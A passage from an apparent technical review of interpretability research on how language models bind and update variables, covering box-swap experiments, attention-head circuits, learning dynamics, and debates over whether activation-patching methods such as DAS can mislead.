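Other tests are easier. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short stories about people carrying objects from place to place. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched human readers, who chose the right location 79% of the time, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the questions were about an object's location, which depends only on its last move, whereas a box's contents can depend on every operation in the text.

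How well models track a binding also depends on the kind of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which compares variables that receive a new value (x = 4), variables that change relative to their old value (x = x + 5), and pairs of variables that swap values. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well when variables received new values. On the other two kinds of change, their performance fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

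Retrieval by attention works well for the first kind of change, because the current value of x is the last one assigned to it and a head can attend to that assignment. After a swap, however, the last line that mentions x does not contain its value.

### Two hypotheses about a swap

Oh and Demberg give each box and its original object a shared binding ID: 0 for Box R and the rabbit, 1 for Box S and the sock, and 2 for Box T and the toy. They compare two hypotheses about the swap:

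- **Global state update:** after the swap sentence, the model builds a complete new set of pairs (R–sock, S–rabbit, T–toy). A later question only has to read off the right pair.
- **Retrieval-conditioned rebinding:** the model keeps the original pairs and some information about the swap. When a question arrives, it applies the swap to the ID of the box in the question.

If the swap involves the boxes with IDs i and j, the second hypothesis has the model apply this function to the ID k in the question:

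ρᵢⱼ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

ρ₀₁ changes Box R's ID from 0 to 1. The model then retrieves the object with ID 1, "sock", from where the text first mentioned it. ρ₀₁ leaves Box T's ID at 2.

The researchers studied Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first traced information with interchange interventions on 300 examples, using pairs of prompts that differed in which box the question asks about, which box it trades with, or which object is the answer.

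In Gemma 2 9B, the activation at the object's original mention affected the final token directly in later layers, without passing through a box label. Information about the boxes took effect mainly from the swap sentence onwards. These results fit retrieval-conditioned rebinding. If the model had built a new R–sock pair after the swap, information about the sock should have passed through an updated representation of Box R.

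Oh and Demberg also copied the activation at the period after the swap sentence. If this activation held a complete new set of pairs, copying it should have changed the answers for all three boxes, but it affected only the box in the original question. Copying the activation at the final colon had a stronger effect for all three boxes. This is weak evidence, because the answer has to reach the colon under either hypothesis. The result at the period is more informative, although it doesn't rule out a new set of pairs spread over several tokens. Both results held with five boxes and an extra swap as a distractor.

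### The heads that redirect retrieval

Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the attention heads involved, as in the earlier work on static boxes. In Gemma 2 9B, they kept 38 of 672 heads, in four groups. One head transmits the position of the swapped box, nine update which position to look up, 17 "dereferencers" pass on the resulting ID, and 11 attend to the object and copy it. They named these roles using the groups in the earlier box circuit as a guide, so the names are partly an interpretation.

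The researchers tested each circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average. An answer counted as correct if the model ranked the right object above the other objects in the prompt.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
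| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Random heads do about as well as guessing among three objects, so each circuit contains most of what the task requires of attention.

In a pointer test of what the dereferencers do, the researchers copied only these heads' attention weights at the final colon from a counterfactual run into the original run. The counterfactual prompt's answer was "egg", the first object in its list. If the heads select a position in the list, the original run should retrieve its own first object, "rabbit". The logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79, which multiplies its odds against a word with an unchanged logit by nearly 900. Copying the answer retrievers' weights instead raised it by only 2.17.

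In a control, the counterfactual prompt had different objects but the same boxes in the same places, and the logit of "egg" rose by just 0.26. This control should be easy to pass, because attention weights contain no words and "egg" does not appear in the original prompt. The rise for "rabbit" is stronger evidence because it shows that these heads direct retrieval to a place in the original list.

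The dereferencers had a similar role in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not clearly in Llama 3.2 3B, which often fails the task. The earlier edits to queries and keys suggested a difference between the model families. Gemma 2 9B showed clear ID matching, while the Llama models responded mainly to the keys. In both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, however, changing the keys at the boxes moved attention but had little effect on the answer, while changing them at the objects affected both. The models may therefore select an address in different ways but still read the answer from the object's original mention.

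### Adding and removing objects

Tang and colleagues studied the original box task, with its put, remove and move operations, in CodeLlama-13B. They trained two kinds of probe on the last token before the answer. Global probes predicted which box each object was in, and local probes predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy (chance was about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance about 0.5).

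Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from the whole context in parallel once the question identifies a box. If the model instead applied the operations one by one, layer by layer, after reaching the question, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but the probes showed no such sequence.

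Putting an object into a box works much like the initial list. The model uses partly different heads to form the binding, but it passes the order index to the last token in the same subspace. Removal works differently. The model marks the object with a "remove tag", and this tag makes the object a less likely answer for every box, not only the one it left. The standard task hides this flaw because no object appears in two boxes. The researchers therefore wrote prompts in which removing an object everywhere would give a wrong answer:

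| Prompt | Object wrongly missing, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly missing, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat prompts are the least convincing evidence, because a person might also assume that the instruction named the wrong box and that the hat is gone. The pill prompts don't have this ambiguity. Erasing the tag at a single layer restored the pill to the model's answer in nearly three quarters of the failures, so the tag causes many of them. In the peach prompts, erasing it helped CodeLlama-13B in only 24% of failures, probably because the model must also register that the put operation came after the removal. The larger model almost always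 got this right, so it cannot rely on a global tag alone.

### Combining many changes

With one swap, a model needs to apply ρ only once. With several, the order matters. Suppose Boxes R and S trade contents, and then S and T do. To find what is in T, we have to work backwards through the swaps:

ρ₀₁(ρ₁₂(2)) = ρ₀₁(1) = 0

This correctly leads to the rabbit. Applying the swaps in the order of the text instead gives ρ₁₂(ρ₀₁(2)) = 1, which leads to the sock. A model that gathers both swaps in parallel must therefore also combine them in the right order. Oh and Demberg did not test this, because only one swap was relevant in their setup.

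Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, directly studied how models combine successive changes. They used permutations, which reorder a list; the simplest kind exchanges two items. They trained or fine-tuned small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of up to 100 permutations of three or five items, teaching them to output the resulting order after every step. They also worked out what probes and activation swaps should show if a model used each of several algorithms, including one that updates the list step by step.

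There was no evidence that the models used the step-by-step algorithm. Many behaved as if they combined neighbouring permutations in groups. For four permutations a, b, c and d, a model can compute (ab) and (cd) at the same time, then combine the two results. Grouping keeps the permutations in order, and each layer doubles the length of the sequence covered, so 100 permutations need only about seven layers. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used a similar grouping to find the answer. Models that used grouping alone generally handled longer sequences better.

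Li and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to natural language. Unlike the box task, their training required models to produce the current state after every operation, so the models could not wait for a question before computing it. Tang and colleagues suggest another difference, which is that operations in the box task name the objects, so a model can retrieve an answer without computing the intermediate states.

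Performance on long logs suggests that current models do not reliably combine many changes. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, although nine of its other responses ran out of space. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final state.

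### Old values that compete with the current one

Reassigning a variable leaves its old value in the context, where attention can still retrieve it. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 variables and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and the errors were mostly values that later updates had replaced. They suggest that people can unbind an outdated value and that language models lack such a mechanism. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), all 39 models tested showed more disruption of later values by earlier ones than of earlier values by later ones. People usually show the opposite pattern.

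Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with repeated reassignments and found that 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right variable. In a related test with dialogues, a linear probe at the last token gave the current value an average probability of 85% even when the model answered with an old one. The current value was therefore available, but the model failed to select it.

In Pythia-160M, removing the attention heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of such errors, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to competition for attention, in which several old values with moderate scores can together receive more attention than one current value with a higher score.

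### Does late resolution count against variables?

Oh and Demberg, Tang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues found no store that the network updates one operation at a time. They disagree about what models do instead. The models trained on permutations compute the state at every step, while the models in the box studies do much of the computation only when they reach the question.

Late resolution is evidence only against a program that overwrites "R = rabbit" with "R = sock" as soon as it reaches the swap. A program that kept the original assignments and a log of changes, then consulted both when asked for R, would still have variables and values. The function ρ also operates on IDs regardless of the boxes' names or contents, as we would expect of a rule about variables.

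The removal tag is harder to reconcile with the idea that models use variables as a program does. Removing a pill from Box 0 should change only the value of Box 0, but CodeLlama-13B often treats the pill in Box 3 as removed too. Delaying the update until the question is asked does not explain this error, because a program could log the changes, apply them only when asked, and still keep the two pills separate. Similarly, a program would return the latest assignment however many came before it, but in these networks each earlier assignment can draw attention away from the current one.

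## How model size and training affect binding mechanisms

CodeLlama-13B often lost track of a peach that was taken out of one box and then put in another, while Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. The models differ in both size and training, so this comparison cannot show which one matters. Other studies come closer to separating these factors by comparing models within a family or training small models from scratch.

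### ID vectors in small and large models

Feng and Steinhardt shifted every tag by one place in CAPITALS prompts with three pairs. The shift worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models (up to LLaMA-30b), and only the larger models clearly showed binding IDs. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so size probably explains the difference in that family. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models converge on the same way of representing bindings. If so, findings about one large model would apply to others.

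However, the shift can fail even in a small model that has tags. The model may not know the capital cities that CAPITALS requires, or it may encode tags less uniformly, so that an averaged vector misses them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used tasks that need no outside knowledge and found the same three mechanisms in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. So above about 2 billion parameters, size seems to affect how well the order index works, as it did in the Qwen family, more than which mechanisms a model has.

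Size may also affect how much a model gains from further training. Kim and colleagues found that extra training on code clearly improved how well the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 tracked changes to the contents of boxes, but the 7-billion version gained little. They measured only the models' answers, so we don't know whether training on code strengthened an existing mechanism, as training on arithmetic did in the box circuit.

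### Three models with a billion active parameters

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. The prompts say where two people live and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Ann lives in". An answer is correct only if the right city is the most probable next token in the whole vocabulary. Pythia 1B got 49% right, OLMo 1B 79% and OLMoE 91%. (OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total, but only some of them process any given token.)

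Pythia ranked the right city above the wrong one in 73% of prompts. Its score of 49%, which Xu describes as roughly chance for a choice between two cities, is lower because it also counts prompts in which some other word came first as failures. OLMo and OLMoE both ranked the right city above the wrong one in 91% of prompts, so the gap between their scores comes almost entirely from prompts in which an unrelated word came first. Pythia is still well behind OLMo, which has a similar number of parameters but different training data and a somewhat different architecture.

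Xu mainly wanted to test whether a head's attention pattern reveals what the head does. For each model, Xu picked the five heads that seemed most relevant because they attended to the right city at the end of the prompt, then replaced their outputs with an average over prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after this and similar replacements.

| Heads replaced | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
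|---|---|---|---|
| Five that attend to the right city | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Same, leaving out heads that mainly attend to the first token | −16.2 | −0.8 | about +3 |
| Heads that mainly attend to the previous token | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Random heads in the same layers as the first row | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

In Pythia, the five heads that looked relevant made the answers worse, each lowering accuracy by 13 to 23 points on its own. Four of them mainly attend to the first token of the prompt, which many heads do when they have nothing to retrieve. Xu found a useful set of heads in Pythia by excluding such first-token heads, but in OLMo the same exclusion removed the heads that mattered.

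Replacing heads with an average raised Pythia's accuracy to 86.4%, even though it adds no information about who lives where. Pythia's activations must already have contained the information needed to answer most of the prompts it got wrong. This makes it harder to compare models of different sizes, because a small model may have working tags and still answer wrongly when other heads interfere.

The importance of previous-token heads in OLMo and OLMoE is harder to interpret because the prompt ends by repeating words from the context, so a model could answer by matching the phrase. Previous-token heads would help with this by carrying the name forward to "lives" and then to "in". The grid experiments avoided this problem by asking questions through examples. Xu's replacements show which heads a model needs, but not whether those heads carry a tag, a name or part of a phrase.

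### Learning to follow a chain of assignments

Pretrained models are usually available only after they have learned to bind. To observe the learning itself, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on nothing but short programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a query. In a shortened example, the lines are

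a = 1, b = a, d = 2, e = d, c = b, f = e, #c:

The last line is a query for the value of c. The model has to follow c to b, b to a, and a to 1, and ignore the lines about d, e and f. Chains in the training programs have one to four steps.

The model learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | Outputs a digit, but with no method for choosing it |
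| 1,200–14,000 | up to 56% | Outputs the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases. The shortcut in the second phase works because the numbers at the end of long chains tend to be near the top of the program. Wu and colleagues had already changed how they generated programs to rule out other shortcuts, because a model could do well on simpler programs by choosing the number at the end of the longest chain.

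To find the final mechanism, researchers swapped in activations from programs with a different number at the end of the chain. When the answer was below line 2, the value moved along the chain of assignments in layers 6 to 9. It reached the queried variable by about layer 10 and then the final colon. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests the model reuses an operation instead of learning a separate one for each step. In four-step programs, however, the signal disappeared after the second assignment in the chain, so part of the route is unknown.

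The line-1 shortcut lasted through the rest of training, while the line-2 shortcut faded as the general mechanism developed. When the answer was on line 1, the model usually moved the number directly to the colon in the first layers, and swaps at the colon changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout this period. The model seems to copy the line-1 number by default and override it when the chain leads elsewhere.

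Keeping the line-1 shortcut makes the model less reliable when program length changes. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the model remained accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, the simplest case, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

### Variables, values and the missing table

Wu and colleagues also looked for separate representations of variables and values. At the right-hand side of each assignment, they found ten directions that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions had it in 87%. This resembles how people think of a variable, as a name with a value stored under it. The model also did about as well on combinations of variable and number left out of training as on those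 included.

But linear probes found no sign of a complete lookup table. They were used at the end of each line to recover the current value of every variable. At the best layer, they got 31% of the assigned values right, and all of them right in only 9% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs, but that cannot be quite right for the program's own lines, because the query comes after them and the model must prepare every chain for a possible query. The probes show that the model does not gather all the results at one token in a form that a linear probe can read.

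The model also handled chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not near the top of the program. A mechanism that starts at layer 6 and needs roughly one layer per step should run out of layers well before step 13. The model might combine links in groups, as the models trained on permutations did, or it might have an easier way to choose the answer. If these programs also had 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three other lines, and therefore few wrong numbers to choose from.

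### How varied the training data must be

Li and Webb asked what makes a network learn an abstract mechanism instead of a shortcut. Most of their experiments use a pattern task, in which the model reads three arbitrary tokens in the form ABA or ABB and must complete a second sequence with the same pattern. A smaller set uses a binding task, in which the model reads two entity–attribute pairs followed by a queried entity. The input is structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words.

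The test for binding IDs exchanged averaged ID vectors at the queried entity in the question and measured how often the model switched to the other entity's attribute. The averages came from half of the entities and the test used the other half, so the vectors had to work for entities that weren't used to estimate them. A similar test for the pattern task exchanged the average activations for the two rules.

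| Task | What varied | Least varied data: share switched | Most varied data: share switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Training examples, from 200 to 100,000 or more | near 0% | 100% |
| Pattern | Vocabulary, from 50 tokens to 500 or more | 0% | near 100% |
| Pattern | Rules, from 2 to 10 | 5% | 95% |
| Pattern | Tokens restricted to one role, from all to none | near 0% | 98% |
| Binding | Vocabulary, from 5 tokens to larger sizes | 23% | near 100% |
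| Binding | Tokens restricted to one role, from all to none | 44% | 100% |

With 200 examples, the models failed to generalize. The models in the fourth row answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly at every level of restriction. When each token always played the same role in training, they could rely on the token's identity instead of an abstract role. These models failed when the test reversed the roles, at least with a vocabulary of 100 tokens.

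Architecture mattered much less. On the pattern task, the exchange still worked in about 90% of cases or more when Li and Webb gave each position its own weights, made queries, keys and values identical, or replaced the dot product in attention. It also worked on both tasks in a network with no attention, although that network took about twice as long to learn the pattern task. The test is less specific for this network because the added vector changes the whole hidden state, not just one token's activation. The inputs also had only five tokens in fixed positions, and attention may matter more when a model has to bind items in texts of any length.

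More training could make up for uniform data. With 50 or 100 tokens, models first solved the pattern task without an abstract representation of the rule and developed one much later. Size had the opposite effect from the one in Pythia and LLaMA. When networks trained with 50 tokens had just learned the task, the exchange worked 96% of the time in one with half a million parameters and never in one with 86 million. The larger network learned the task in fewer steps, but the exchange began to work only after about 6.5 times that many. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network had too little capacity for the statistical shortcut. They did not repeat this comparison on the binding task.

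### From purpose-trained models to pretrained ones

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce clean binding in a transformer without a built-in mechanism for it. They are weaker evidence about how pretrained models bind, because the researchers chose data that made shortcuts fail, and ordinary text isn't selected that way. Ordinary text also resembles Li and Webb's least favourable condition in one respect, since a name like "Ann" nearly always refers to a person and rarely serves as an attribute. Yet exchanging ID vectors works almost perfectly in LLaMA-30b. The difference may be partly because Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles when they tested models trained with restricted roles. They also note that their networks developed only some of the attention heads that earlier work had found in pretrained models on similar pattern tasks.

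In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) tested the same prediction in both kinds of model. They trained a small transformer on lists of up to eight coloured shapes, each linked to an item, and asked which item went with a colour. On longer lists, it was right 37.2% of the time. After they trained it further on pictures of the shapes and on a mixture of pictures and text, still with at most eight shapes, its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

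Swaps modelled on those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed why. The text-trained model retrieved almost entirely by position, while the model that had also seen pictures mostly matched content, which corresponds to the lexical mechanism. Because a shape can be anywhere in a picture, position no longer helped the model find it. Inserting meaningless tokens between the text pairs, without pictures, raised accuracy to 57.5% and made retrieval slightly more lexical.

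Buzeta and colleagues and Li and Webb use "symbolic" differently, so their studies do not disagree when one finds symbolic binding in a text-trained model and the other doesn't. Buzeta and colleagues use the word for matching by content and treat position as a shortcut. Li and Webb use it for their ID vectors, which stand for "first pair" and "second pair". Buzeta and colleagues would call that retrieval by position.

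Buzeta and colleagues then ran the swaps on pretrained Qwen models and on the vision-language models that Qwen's developers built from them. The table gives the ratio of lexical to positional signal strength.

| Generation | Text-only model | Version with vision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The ratio rises in every generation, as the small model would predict, though only slightly in the first two. The vision versions also had much other training, so images may not be the cause. The small model's prediction is wrong for text-only training, where it retrieved almost entirely by position. In all three text-only Qwen models, the lexical signal is already stronger than the positional one. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that ordinary text is too irregular for position alone to work well, which would fit the effect of the meaningless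 tokens.

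## What the interventions can and cannot establish

Most results on binding, including the signal ratios that Buzeta and colleagues report for the Qwen models, rest on the inference that a model uses a variable if swapping the corresponding activations changes its answer as predicted. But a swap can also produce the predicted answer by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use, and a hypothesis that is right about only some prompts can still have a fairly high success rate.

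### Which prompts a hypothesis fits

Li and colleagues showed that one location in a small network only appeared to hold the final answer. They also developed a method for finding the prompts that a hypothesis fits. They link two prompts if copying activations between them gives the predicted answer in both directions. If the hypothesis holds for all prompts, every pair is linked. If it holds for only some, those prompts should form a dense cluster.

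Finding the largest fully linked cluster takes too long in general, so the researchers use an approximate search. They start a cluster from each of the ten prompts with the most links and keep adding the prompt that leaves it densest, as long as at least 98% of its pairs stay linked. The largest cluster they find is the region where the hypothesis fits.

They tested the positional hypothesis in Gemma-2-2B, using lists of ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". They took 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and swapped the whole layer-15 activation at the last token between every pair of prompts. Only 24% of the pairs met the condition for a link. The cluster consisted mainly of prompts about groups 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from zero), and most prompts about groups 3 to 8 fell outside it. This is the U-shape that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, but here the search had no information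 about which group each question concerned.

The 24% figure makes the hypothesis look worse than an ordinary IIA would, because a pair counts as linked only if the swap succeeds in both directions. If the two outcomes are independent, the share of linked pairs is the square of the IIA, so 24% corresponds to an IIA of about 0.49.

Li and colleagues then trained two classifiers to predict whether a new prompt belongs in the cluster. One uses only the queried group's position. The other uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

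| Classifier's input | IIA among prompts assigned to the cluster | Pairs linked |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the queried group | 90% | 81% |
| Features of the model's activations | 98% | 97% |

The classifiers are evidence that the cluster did not arise by chance. Anyone who searches for prompts that fit a hypothesis will find some, but a chance cluster would not help predict which new prompts fit.

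The second classifier's advantage suggests that prompts that query a group in the same position can differ in how well the positional hypothesis describes them, and that the model's activations contain information about this difference. The averaged distributions behind the mixture model cannot reveal it. However, a classifier can also raise its IIA by accepting fewer prompts, so the comparison is fair only if both classifiers accept about the same number.

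A high IIA within a cluster is also uninformative if the swaps there should leave the answer unchanged. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language people speak in a city. Its overall IIA was only 14.3%, but the method found a cluster of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages. But if both cities in a swap are English-speaking, the expected answer is "English" before and after, so a subspace with no effect would also get a high IIA. The binding cluster avoids this problem because it mixes four groups, and most of its swaps should change which group the model retrieves.

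### A direction that matters only during a swap

Even if a hypothesis fits every prompt, the swap itself may have created the effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x and output = 2h₂ + h₃

The number reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x, but no later computation uses h₁. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output, but it is zero for every input.

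Suppose the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We can now try four swaps:

| Part replaced | Activation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two activations differ by 4 in h₁ and are equal in h₂. A swap along the diagonal adds half of this difference, 2, to each unit. This activates the dormant unit, h₂, which then adds 4 to the output, exactly the change that a successful swap should produce. By the usual test, the diagonal direction holds x, although the network normally sends nothing through it.

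The example matters for distributed alignment search (DAS) because DAS looks for whatever direction makes the swap succeed. The same situation can easily arise in the hidden layers of MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP expands each token's vector to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer cannot affect the MLP's output. Activations can still differ along those dimensions from one prompt to another, just as h₁ does.

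Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and stop where the other belongs. For example, the right answer after "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to" is Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass the last token a signal about the position of the repeated name. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this signal inside an MLP that seemed to play almost no part in the task, and another in the residual stream. They measured how much a swap reduced the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the intended effect of the swap.

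| Activation replaced at the last token | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part that the main copying heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

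The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the toy network. Most of its effect disappears when the part of it that the network ignores is removed, and swapping the entire hidden layer's activations has a slight effect the opposite way. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction, however, passes the same checks.

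They argue that the residual stream is generally a safer place to swap activations because every update to a token passes through it. An MLP is only a side branch, so a swap there can add a signal that bypasses the model's usual route.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions are part of how a network represents information, and that a good method should find them.

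Their main technical argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. They apply the test to h₃ in the toy network. After they remove the part of this direction that cannot affect the output, a swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, so four fifths of the effect disappears.

That result depends on the length of the vector that remains. Removing part of h₃ leaves a shorter vector, and a swap along a direction requires a vector of length one. If we scale the remainder back to length one, the output is 5 again. Scaling the remainder of the misleading diagonal also gives 5, because the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃ and both remainders point along that combination. The toy example therefore shows that the test can fail to distinguish a genuine direction from a misleading one, not that it wrongly rejects the genuine one.

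Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They note that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 evidence is weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead over the wrong name halves but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's preference is much stronger than the one in this example. The right name is typically about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and a 46.7% reduction would bring the ratio down to about 6. One component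 rarely changes an answer by itself, so this is a substantial effect for an MLP that should have none.

Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions to change a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only produce one particular answer. The name experiment does not have this flaw, because its test sentences used new names and templates.

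Part of the dispute is about what an explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) points out that a direction can be useful for predicting and controlling a model even if it misrepresents the mechanism. Binding researchers want to know how a model normally finds the attribute, so a direction that works only during a swap is not enough to answer their question. Replacing the whole component as well is a useful check, because a variable that the component normally supplies should still have its effect when the whole component is replaced.

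### Joining two directions that are both in use

Swaps in the residual stream can still give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which no direction has to be dormant. A model that writes correct English uses "is" with singular subjects and "are" with plural ones, so some direction in its activations controls the number of the verb. Another direction may separate sentences about a man from sentences about a woman, although the model does not use gender to choose between "is" and "are". Swapping activations along a combination of the two directions turns a difference in gender into a change in number, and the model then appears to follow the rule "man is, woman are".

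They found such features with DAS in two tasks, subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction depends on a part of the network that is dormant on normal inputs. Here the model uses the steering direction all the time, so checking for dormant directions would miss the problem.

A similar mistake could happen with binding. One direction might separate questions about early groups from questions about late ones without affecting retrieval, while another controls which attribute the model chooses. A search trained to transfer the order index could combine the two directions. Running the same search for a rule that the model clearly does not follow would be a useful control. If that search also succeeds, success with the order index is weak evidence that the model uses that index.

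### Maps that can fit any program

DAS only rotates activations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps between the network and the program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can perfectly align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task.

The proof assumes, among other things, that different prompts never produce the same activation, so the activation identifies the prompt. A flexible enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer, which means the map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

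Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. On the task with Mary and John, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

The same study also suggests a safeguard, which is to test on names that did not appear in the training prompts. The non-linear map failed under that condition. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new words. Binding experiments that test new names and attributes are therefore much less vulnerable to this problem than the theorem alone suggests.

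Restricting the search to linear maps also helps, but the justification is partly empirical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses. But researchers mostly search with linear methods, so they would often miss one. In the Llama models where Oh and Demberg's averaged edits to queries had no effect, for example, the heads might compare IDs in a more complex form. A more flexible search might detect this, but it would also be more likely to find a match that the model doesn't use.

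### More than one explanation of the same network

Even when the map is simple, the prompts are new and the IIA is perfect, another explanation may fit the results equally well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a program and a network under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

Méloux and colleagues counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. They took two different programs for this function and tried every way of assigning the programs' variables to neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 1.00, some for each program.

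They also searched in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the whole task alone and then interpreting their neurons. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. The problem became worse in larger networks, with the median number of perfect assignments rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

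These results do not transfer directly to language models. A function of two true-or-false inputs has only four cases, so few swaps could distinguish two programs. Binding prompts allow far more swaps, and reordering the groups already separates the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. But a new kind of prompt can rule out an alternative only if that alternative would produce a different answer. In the stories about beliefs, for example, no swap separates the drink's own index from the index of the whole group.

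Either description is enough to redirect the model to the second drink, but finding out how many variables the model keeps requires a story in which the two indices differ.

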